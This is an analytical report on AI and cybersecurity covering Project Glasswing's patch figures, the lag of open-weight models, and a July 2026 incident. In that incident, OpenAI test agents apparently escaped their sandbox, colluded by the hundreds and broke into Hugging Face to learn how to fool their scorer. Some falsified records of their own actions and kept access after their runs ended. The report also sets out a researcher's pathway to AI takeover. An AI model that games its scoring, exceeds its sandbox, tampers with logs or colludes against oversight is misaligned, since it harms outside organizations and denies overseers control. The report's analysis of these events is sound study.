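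OSS Scanner moves the job of sorting reports from paid reviewers to a project's maintainers, adding to the maintainers' work. The maintainers of curl, which a vast number of other programs use to transfer data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Security firms, by contrast, confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic. Curl is only one project, and its confirmation rate may be unusually low because experts have searched its code for years.

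TNW (2026), a technology news site, reported in August that Anthropic was putting $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, partly to pay for writing and automating patches. Anthropic announced a scanning program at the same time, and a person would have to approve every patch made under it. This rule is sensible because a bad patch in a popular library can break thousands of programs, but it means patches still can't be released faster than people can review them.

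Anthropic's totals do not cover the last step, installation. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, and notes that users may not have installed it. One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview had worked out how to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so an attacker could have run a convincing copy of a bank's site. Even with the library patched, many devices will stay vulnerable until the manufacturer issues an update and the owner installs it.

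The time it takes to patch software varies enormously. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contrasts the Chrome browser, which receives frequent updates, with the software behind critical infrastructure, which can go unpatched for years or decades although its failure would do the most harm. Some plants cannot shut down for an update. Others depend on old programs whose developers have gone out of business, or on equipment that works only with outdated software.

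### Why the counts of fixes differ

The security vendor VulnCheck reached a much lower total than Anthropic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes among the 37,966 open-source findings, about 0.6 percent, and called this "a staggering failure". Other figures from the same program, which measure different things, look like a great success.

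| Figure | What it counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 75 (May) | Serious open-source flaws that maintainers patched | 530 serious flaws reported |
| 217 (November) | Flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 ledger entries, or 37,966 candidates |
| 629 (November) | Open-source flaws that Anthropic knows maintainers patched | 5,087 flaws reported |
| 271 (by May) | Flaws that Mozilla found and fixed in Firefox 150 | No total given |
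| 129,000 (April to July) | Verified flaws at some of the Glasswing partners | No count of fixes |

It is fairer to judge maintainers against the 5,087 flaws they had been told about. Anthropic counts 629 patches, or 12 percent of those flaws, which is still low after seven months. Dividing 217 by 37,966 understates the maintainers' performance because most of the 37,966 were candidates that no security firm had reviewed, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

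The count of 217 fixes is also too low. It comes from a public ledger that lists only 7,349 findings and omits the details of each until its disclosure period ends. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity has tracked 442 publicly numbered vulnerabilities he credits to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. But Anthropic's larger count of fixes is hard to check. In September, VulnCheck could not reconcile the ledger with Anthropic's claim of 421 fixes. By November, the claimed total had risen by 208, while the ledger showed only 15 more.

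The count of 629 may be too low, because maintainers sometimes release a fix without publishing a security advisory, so that attackers won't notice what changed. Anthropic then learns of the fix only by scanning the new code, and nobody knows how many of these silent patches it has missed. The share would rise from 12 percent to half only if it had missed about 1,900, which seems unlikely.

The ledger marks about 1,650 findings as duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as findings that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck's Garrity misreads the label to mean that other people found and fixed those flaws while Anthropic's reports were still pending. A duplicate of a real bug still counts as real, so the share of confirmed findings could rise to 94 percent even as the number of duplicates grew.

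More than a fifth of the ledger's entries are duplicates, so similar models seem to find many of the same flaws, though some duplicates may come from a single flaw that caused several different crashes. If an attacker's model finds the same flaws as the defenders' models just as often, Garfinkel and Dafoe's first assumption fails in the defenders' favor. But in that case, the thousands of flaws now waiting for patches are also the ones a rival model is most likely to find.

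The pipeline can move quickly inside one organization. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Mozilla employs the engineers who know the code, decides for itself what to fix, and sends updates to users automatically. Business customers also used one of Anthropic's public models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they were fixing their own code.

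The figure of 129,000 comes from the same kind of organization. The Hacker News reports that partners verified at least that many flaws between April and July, and that scans of open-source software added 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws were rated high or critical. Anthropic based the total on a survey of only some partners and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. The total counts flaws found, and some of them may still be unpatched. Large companies can patch in bulk, though. *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the company's October 2026 release, which fixed one flaw that attackers were already using.

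Garrity also argues that the danger was exaggerated, because attackers have used only two of the 442 vulnerabilities he tracked. One was in Ghost, a publishing system, and the other was in a file-sharing program. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because defenders found all 442 first and kept many of them secret until a patch was ready, so the low count could also mean that the head start worked. The count also excludes any flaws that attackers found with their own models. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Garrity's fairer complaint that the work of sorting reports is shifting onto the maintainers whom Glasswing promised to help.

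### Races and rushed patches

A patch protects the people who install it, but attackers can often work out the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, then look for machines that still have it. Researchers conventionally wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, to give users time to update. An AI model can read the change and write an attack much faster than most people can, which leaves users less time.

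In 2017, many computer owners failed to patch a Windows flaw before attackers exploited it. The US National Security Agency had found the flaw and kept it for its own use, and Microsoft released a patch in March. Hackers published the agency's attack code in April. In May, the WannaCry worm used that code to infect hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Most of the victims could have installed the patch two months earlier.

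An attacker with a capable model can develop an attack without waiting for someone to leak one. If working attacks appear within days of a patch, a website whose owner takes three months to update is exposed for most of that time. Owners can limit access to a vulnerable service until they install the patch, but a hospital or a power company can't do that for long.

The obvious response is to install patches faster, but patches can themselves break systems. Organizations test updates because a change that works on most computers can still break an important one. Suppose each fix has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious failure. An organization that installs 100 fixes in a month has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure. If it installs 1,413, as many as Microsoft released in October, the chance is 13 percent. Skipping tests to save time also makes each fix riskier.

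One bad software update can do damage around the world. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the program that watches its customers' computers for attacks, crashing about 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand.

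That update did not repair a vulnerability, but CrowdStrike sent it to everyone at once to keep up with attackers, which is also why people rush patches. A defender who fears another such outage will spend longer testing, which delays the defense.

### What the stronger model could not speed up

Whoever has the better model now has an advantage in finding software flaws. Anthropic says that the share of known vulnerabilities language models find on the CyberGym test rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. An unrestricted developer with an equally good model could search the same code just as well, so restrained developers have an advantage in finding flaws only while their models are better.

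A better model has helped much less with fixing flaws than with finding them, because fixing depends on people and institutions. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, although finding vulnerabilities was easier than ever. The program has worked well where one well-funded organization owns the code and can update its users' machines, but poorly where a volunteer writes the patch and thousands of strangers have to install it.

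This makes it hard to say which side the program has favored overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that "offense-defense balance" can refer to the money each side spends, the damage attacks do, or how difficult attacks are, and doubts that it is very useful to ask which side is ahead. Glasswing has made Firefox harder to attack. For a neglected library, it has produced a longer list of known flaws, which is safe only while the list stays secret and no attacker's model finds the same flaws.

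An attacker who can choose targets would go for a neglected software library. Software security follows the weakest-link rule here, so strong security at Apple or Google does not make up for a power company that cannot install a patch. Glasswing's second group of partners included power, water and healthcare organizations for this reason. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. That is still far from killing a large part of humanity. To do that through software alone, an attacker would have to keep many essential services down for a long time while their operators tried to restore them.

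The most promising use of the head start may be to check new code before anyone releases it. Fixing a flaw before release avoids the slow steps of getting an outside review, publishing an advisory and installing a patch. Programmers can also use AI to rewrite old systems in languages that prevent whole classes of errors. Neither method does much to protect a pumping station that runs a twenty-year-old program and cannot be shut down for an update.

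## Open-weight models that anyone can run without safeguards

Anthropic expected other developers to have a model like Claude Mythos Preview soon, and about five months later anyone could download one. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can also build complete cyberattacks on its own. They published this for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but an independent estimate described below puts GLM-5.3 at about the same level.

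A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, strengthen its safeguards when somebody gets around them, and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Users can then remove the safeguards, run the model on private machines that nobody monitors, and pass on copies that the developer cannot recall.

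Users can then get around other developers' restrictions by switching models. Someone whom Anthropic turns away, for example, can use GLM-5.3. In the earlier arithmetic, *p* was the chance that a given developer deploys without limits. Once one developer has published a model, an unrestricted deployment at that level of capability is practically certain, and the risk depends on *q* and on how many people try to do harm.

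The largest open-weight models are too big for a home computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, so most users would have to rent a server. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

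Z.ai took precautions. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes a program that gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that the company also screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. But screening and monitoring work only when Z.ai, or someone who shares its aims, runs the model.

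### How far behind the open models are

Restrained developers therefore have a head start only until an open-weight model catches up with theirs. The AI researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the lag at about three months on 3 December. Raschka measured how long before then a publicly available closed model had first matched the best open one on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, an index of general ability. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

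The 93-day figure grows by one every day until someone publishes a better open model. The more useful number for defenders is 64 days, the time from the release of Fable 5.1 until Moonshot published Kimi's weights and anyone could have the capability. By the same measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

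Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in October. On Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, in March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The two estimates differ partly because they cover different abilities and different models. Lee and Barry's estimate appeared nearly three weeks before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Epoch AI's general index gives a result between the two. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averages the gap since January.

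Government tests of an earlier open model, GLM-5.2, suggest that open models trail closed ones by less in hacking than in general ability. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had the general ability of a closed model from December 2025 and the hacking ability of one from February 2026. AISI tested the same model on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated company networks. It matched closed models that were four months older on the tasks, and one that was almost seven months older on a network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months between open and closed models.

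In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model had matched a closed model from June on three new and better-defended networks. AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had stayed roughly the same since July.

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
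| Edwards and Emberson, May | General | Average since January | 4 |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Lee and Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 5 |

The measured lag may depend as much on the choice of test as on the subject. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with secret ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so secret tests are probably a better guide to what a model can do in a new situation. If so, Raschka's figure of three months may be too low.

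Open models could also catch up with closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that they lag by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. That length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. AISI's December result shows no sign of this yet, and closed developers may have stronger unreleased models.

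### The time to adapt

A few months' lag helps if defenders use it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) explains why there is usually a lag. As chips and training methods improve, a given level of ability costs less to reach, so more people can afford it, but the biggest spenders can also build something better. They therefore tend to reach a dangerous capability first, and can warn others and help build defenses before it spreads.

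Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, called this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that trying to stop the spread of AI indefinitely would require very intrusive controls, and that governments should concentrate on preparing for that spread.

How much an adaptation period helps depends on how it compares with the speed of the defenders. Let *H* be the head start and *h* the time in which defenders halve their exposure, meaning the number of openings that the new capability would let an attacker use. The share of the exposure that remains when the capability spreads is

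2^(−*H*/*h*)

If defenders have a head start of 6.5 months, the middle of Lee and Barry's range, those who halve their exposure every 3 months still have 22 percent of their original exposure when the capability spreads. Those who need 12 months to halve it still have 69 percent.

| Time to halve exposure | 3-month head start | 6.5-month head start | 13-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13% | 1% | 0.01% |
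| 3 months | 50% | 22% | 5% |
| 12 months | 84% | 69% | 47% |

A slow defender gains more from working faster than from having more time to prepare. Doubling the head start from 6.5 to 13 months reduces its remaining exposure from 69 to 47 percent, while halving exposure every 3 months reduces it to 22 percent even with the original 6.5-month head start. This supports Toner's emphasis on preparation, although governments can also lengthen the head start, for example with chip controls.

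The formula assumes that defenders start on the first day. In practice, someone first has to recognize the capability, tell defenders about it and give them the tools. Project Glasswing's patching record suggests that this leaves many defenders little time. They get no head start at all if someone steals the leading model's weights or the leading developer publishes them.

Exposure may not fall smoothly either, because a published fix can help attackers find the flaw it repairs. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in the browser Firefox in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. Firefox's programmers publish security fixes in the source code before users receive the update. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the number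 of Firefox users at more than 200 million. An organization that takes a year to install updates gives an attacker with the same model far more time than Firefox does.

### The defenders who are exposed longest

The slowest defenders therefore matter more than the average one, because an attacker who can choose a target will choose from among them. Suppose half of all organizations cut their exposure in half every 3 months and the rest do so every 12 months. After 6.5 months, about 45 percent of the total exposure remains, three quarters of it in the slower group. After 13 months, only 26 percent remains, 90 percent of it in the slower group.

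*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. Many are ordinary organizations in rich countries. In a UK government survey, 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19 percent had trained any staff in security in the past year.

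Spending so little on security can be a reasonable bet. Skilled attackers are scarce, and there are many more vulnerable companies than criminals have time to attack. A company also rarely pays for the harm a breach does to its customers. Most companies therefore spend more only after an attack.

AI makes cyberattacks cheaper to attempt, which can make more firms worth attacking. Suppose one in a hundred attacks on a small firm succeeds and earns $20,000, so the average attempt brings in $200. Criminals who spend $2,000 worth of their time on each attempt will leave the firm alone. AISI estimated that a long run of GLM-5.2 on its simulated network cost $46, about half the cost of a comparable closed model. At that price, attacking the same firm becomes profitable. An attack on a real network may cost more than one on a simulation without active defenders, but it would have to cost over four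 times as much before the criminals lost money.

Attackers may also fear arrest less. The paper notes that investigators identify many attackers by human habits, such as how they design attacks or reuse old code. When an AI does most of the work, investigators have fewer of these habits to recognize. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that organized cybercrime has no single bottleneck, and that AI running on the criminals' own machines could help with many of its tasks at once.

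Hospitals are in a worse position than most firms of their size because they depend on equipment they cannot easily switch off or replace. They also cannot count on being unprofitable targets to protect them, since an attacker who wants to cause harm does not need them to pay.

Other governments can also cut off poorer states' access to defensive tools. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licenses before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude that a country without a leading AI developer should not rely on foreign companies for its defense. They recommend open-weight models as one of several safeguards against losing access.

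Z.ai makes a similar argument. According to Baptista and Chen, it wants small security teams and open-source developers to have advanced defensive tools, not just a few companies with closed models. This is a serious argument against restraint, because a model that Anthropic withholds cannot help a ministry outside the program. Defenders can also run an open-weight model inside their own network without sending confidential data to a foreign company, and one proved useful in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026.

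Slow defenders lack trained staff as well as tools. A national security agency with trained staff can download a model and put it to work within weeks, but a clinic with no security staff has nobody to run the model, check its results or restart the machines after an update. Open weights probably narrow the gap between rich and middling defenders while making the weakest easier to attack.

### Misuse so far and what limited it

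The best-documented campaign involved a closed model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected that a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, was using Claude to spy on about thirty organizations. As Woodward and Rogoyski describe it, the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work but broke into only a few of its targets. It also exaggerated its findings and invented results, so people had to check them. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the spies used its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, only the victims and their security companies could have noticed.

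Clear cases with open models are harder to find. In August 2026 Axios reported that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents being used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is a program that lets a model take actions. Because an open-source agent can run on a closed model, this is only suggestive evidence of what open weights add.

Ordinary security has limited the damage. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, AI campaigns have so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. Organizations without these weaknesses have mostly been safe. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in March that AI attackers tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Both findings describe the models available at the time, and attackers can still do a great deal of harm by repeating old methods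 against thousands of careless organizations.

So many critical software flaws came to light in October 2026 that people began to call the month "Black October". They included PHP2Shell, a flaw in the programming language PHP, and flaws in GitLab, where programmers store and share code.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mentions reports that emergency teams were under strain and says this "seems like the system working". Lambert expects the flood of new vulnerabilities to continue for a long time before levelling off. Late in the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions, but Lambert notes that the industry is a poor guide to whether new vulnerabilities are causing new harm because it has a long history of hacks. Even a working system has little spare capacity when it is under strain, and an attacker who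 wanted to do as much harm as possible would wait for such a month.

### No catastrophe yet

People have been able to download large models and remove their safeguards for years, and no catastrophe has followed. Nobody knows how many unrestricted copies are running, but according to the strict weakest-link view, one is enough for catastrophe. That view is therefore false for models as capable as those published so far.

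The best-known defenders of the claim that one unrestricted AI deployment is enough for catastrophe are Yudkowsky and Soares, who write about superintelligence, and Bostrom, who writes about technology that makes mass destruction easy. None of them makes the claim about present models. If a model lacks the abilities that one of these arguments assumes, its failure to take over the world is not evidence against that argument.

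The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weaker evidence about the next model than the number of past releases suggests. Mozilla's report lists sixteen notable open releases. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of leading to catastrophe, there would still be a 44 percent chance of seeing none. Even at 17 percent per release, there would be no catastrophe about one time in twenty. These figures are based on equal risk from every release, but the later models are much more capable. And in early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had been public for only a month, which is too short to rule out an attack that takes longer to prepare.

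The estimated risk is smaller when counted per user, but it is no more reassuring. If 10,000 people had run a model without limits and none had caused a catastrophe, the chance per user would probably be below 0.03 percent. If the chance were 0.03 percent, another 10,000 users would have a 95 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

If nothing has happened because defenses held against capable attackers, those defenses may continue to hold. But at least part of the reason is that open-weight models have been weak, and that protection ends when they improve. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on 41 known flaws in a browser component. It never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so on about twenty flaws. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once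 in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

That weakness did not last long. By December, its successor had matched a closed model from June on three networks with stronger defenses, though neither model could complete AISI's hardest one. If open-weight models stay five to seven months behind closed ones, then by about the middle of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as the best public closed models of December 2026.

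## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking ability, some of the agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models and datasets. The agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products, so this was an unrestricted deployment inside OpenAI. It is also the closest thing so far to a real test of whether others can contain such a deployment.

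OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and given them ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI reported in August that the agents rarely gave up on a task and became more likely to look for ways to cheat the longer they worked. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use only with safeguards.

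### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI's own staff and monitoring tools had noticed trouble weeks earlier.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym but advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
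| July 7 | The tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises another alert |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and stops the test |

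The staff who answered the June alert worked out that the agents were using an internal service to send each other messages. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for handling such incidents still did not realize this or see why it mattered. They had the known flaws fixed and resumed the tests within two days, and the agents found another way out the next day.

OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the attack on Hugging Face. Its July 19 alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network that played no part in the attack. While investigating that alert, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls the monitoring inadequate and notes that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents.

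The safeguards that OpenAI had left out would probably have helped. OpenAI's usual review system flagged most of the dangerous actions when the company later ran it on records of the incident. In another experiment, the standard instructions and software that come with OpenAI's coding product cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test by more than 99 percent. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI's tests of its own products, but they suggest that safeguards work well, but only when the developer uses them.

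OpenAI switched it off to measure what the models could do, which was sensible. But the company had focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on the agents that help its programmers and paid less attention to research tests, so its least restricted agents were among the least monitored. In the earlier example of twenty developers, OpenAI's public products would place it among the careful nineteen, but this test would make it the twentieth. Every developer that measures dangerous abilities this way runs an unrestricted system for a while, so estimating *p*, the chance of an unrestricted deployment, from public releases alone gives too low a number.

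### AI on the defenders' side

Hugging Face had no reason to expect an attack by OpenAI's agents, but it noticed one before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real signs of trouble from routine activity in its security records. That system connected several signs and raised an alert.

To find out what the intruder had done, the staff then gave AI agents the full record of the attack, more than 17,000 events, and asked them to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, while Hugging Face says it would usually take days. The company closed the flaws that had let the intruder in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

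Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. July 11 was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day. That suggests the weekend slowed its response.

By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of the company's production workers, the programs that process users' datasets. They had also gained administrator control of one group of machines and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets that its users download. An attacker who wanted to do harm might have altered those first. The defense limited the damage, but a determined saboteur would still have had time to do some.

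### Safeguards that also stop defenders

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models. This required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

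The software developer Simon Willison thinks such restrictions may be making people less safe. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), he finds it infuriating that a company under attack from OpenAI's models could not use those models to defend itself. Hugging Face, however, wrote that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before they need one.

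A safeguard of this kind helps only if it hinders attackers more than defenders. In an invented example, 100 attackers each have a 10 percent chance of success, so about 10 succeed. A safeguard makes 30 of them give up, but it also slows defenders, which raises the remaining attackers' chance of success to 15 percent. About 10.5 then succeed, slightly more than without the safeguard. If vetted defenders are exempt, the chance stays at 10 percent and only about 7 attackers succeed, which is why the exemption is worth the effort.

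OpenAI already had such an exemption in July, a program that gave trusted security teams fuller access, but it added Hugging Face only after the attack (OpenAI, 2026). A company can't easily complete a vetting process during an intrusion, so defenders who might need these models have to apply in advance, and most will not expect to need them.

The refusals came after the alarm had gone off, and Hugging Face does not say how much they delayed the investigation. Because hosting open-weight models is its business, Hugging Face was unusually well placed to find a substitute for the models that refused, and a hospital would have had a harder time. Restraint did hinder the defenders in this case, but the episode shows that particular safeguards were too crude, not that defenders would be better off if every attacker could use the best models too.

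The incident also complicates the case against open-weight models. Anyone can remove the safeguards from GLM-5.2, which makes it useful to attackers but also made it the model that defenders could use in their response. Stopping Z.ai from publishing it would have deprived them of a tool that helped contain an unrestricted system from an American company.

### Twelve hundred agents

OpenAI asked two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents behaved. The groups found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, communicated with each other between July 7 and 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity and the internal model for most of the rest.

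OpenAI had said in July that the agents were after the test's solutions. The investigators found that within four hours of starting to cooperate, the agents already had a way to produce the answers. But the agents wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if it detected their cheating. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

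Some agents also tampered with records of their own actions. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained deliberately false entries, although all those the investigators saw were small, easily noticed experiments. Greenblatt writes that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They generally stated their plans in their written reasoning, so a person or a monitor reading along could have understood what was happening.

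The agents had separate tasks but helped each other anyway. Some ended their own runs early, risking failure, to gather information for the others. This makes the collusion against humans discussed earlier look harder to prevent by rewarding informers. But most of the agents were copies of one model, and OpenAI had trained its models to work together, so their behavior is weak evidence of how systems from rival developers would treat each other.

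OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from that one week, and the agreement covered only the agents' behavior and reasoning. It excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. These questions matter most for containment, and the answers rest on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own accounts, which outsiders did not check.

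The three investigators also had only six days at OpenAI's offices. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack, to read the material. They do not believe that agent deceived them, but they cannot rule it out. The two groups took no payment from OpenAI.

### Whether this was halfway to a takeover

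Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal post that the incident felt more than 50 percent of the way to a full AI takeover, compared with the typical publicly documented cheating of six months before. In those earlier cases, single agents altered a test or looked up the answers. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on long projects to undermine the humans' scoring system and cover their own tracks.

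Cotra expects that a takeover would begin inside an AI company. Agents would first set up a hidden operation on the company's own computers, then weaken the systems that might find it and bring newer, more capable models over to their side. Meanwhile, the company would hand more and more of its work to AI, until the hidden group controlled the development of the company's next models. If governments and armies had come to depend on those models, the group could seize power. Cotra thinks leading agents will probably be able to set up such an operation within about six months, which is a much weaker prediction than a takeover in that time. She also worries that there may never be another warning as clear as this intrusion, because later groups may hide better.

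The most obvious objection is that the agents were only pursuing a good test score. They did not seek money or influence, and the ones that ended their runs early were not trying to survive. Cotra accepts that they had no long-term plan, but replies that they could easily have hidden from people if they had aimed at that instead of at the scorer. This is plausible as a claim about ability. But an agent would also need a reason to spend months gaining control of a company, and nothing in the incident shows that training is producing one. Still, a narrow goal led to an attack on an outside company, which few people would have predicted from the instructions.

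The access the agents gained outlasted them, although critics can correctly point out that individual agents did not try to persist. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of a service inside OpenAI. No agent had to plan this, and an operation could survive in the same way even if every agent in it stopped within a day.

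Hugging Face stopped the agents within days, and OpenAI stopped them within hours of understanding what was going on. OpenAI closed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and blocked the test. By July 25 it had stopped all use of the internal model except for one version, which staff found and shut down on July 29. But signs of the problem had been visible to OpenAI for weeks. Cotra's path requires a company to keep misreading what its own agents are doing, as OpenAI did from June 27 to July 20.

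"More than halfway" also implies that progress toward a takeover can be measured on a single scale. The agents' progress in July was all in software. The remaining steps include gaining control of a company's research without anyone noticing for months, and then gaining control of weapons or factories. Agents close to the first of these steps might be nowhere near the second. Cotra's estimate is best read as a warning about how quickly behavior changed in six months, since it gives no reason to think that each later step is equally easy.

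Cotra told Axios that relying on stronger test environments is a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in another six months. She wants common, enforced rules, and she wants developers to remove the agents' motive to cheat. Two members of Congress had already cited the intrusion in a bill on shutting down dangerous models, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

### Break-ins that the victims missed

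OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. The company began the search on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day had found three cases in 141,006 test runs. Its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations, mostly through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

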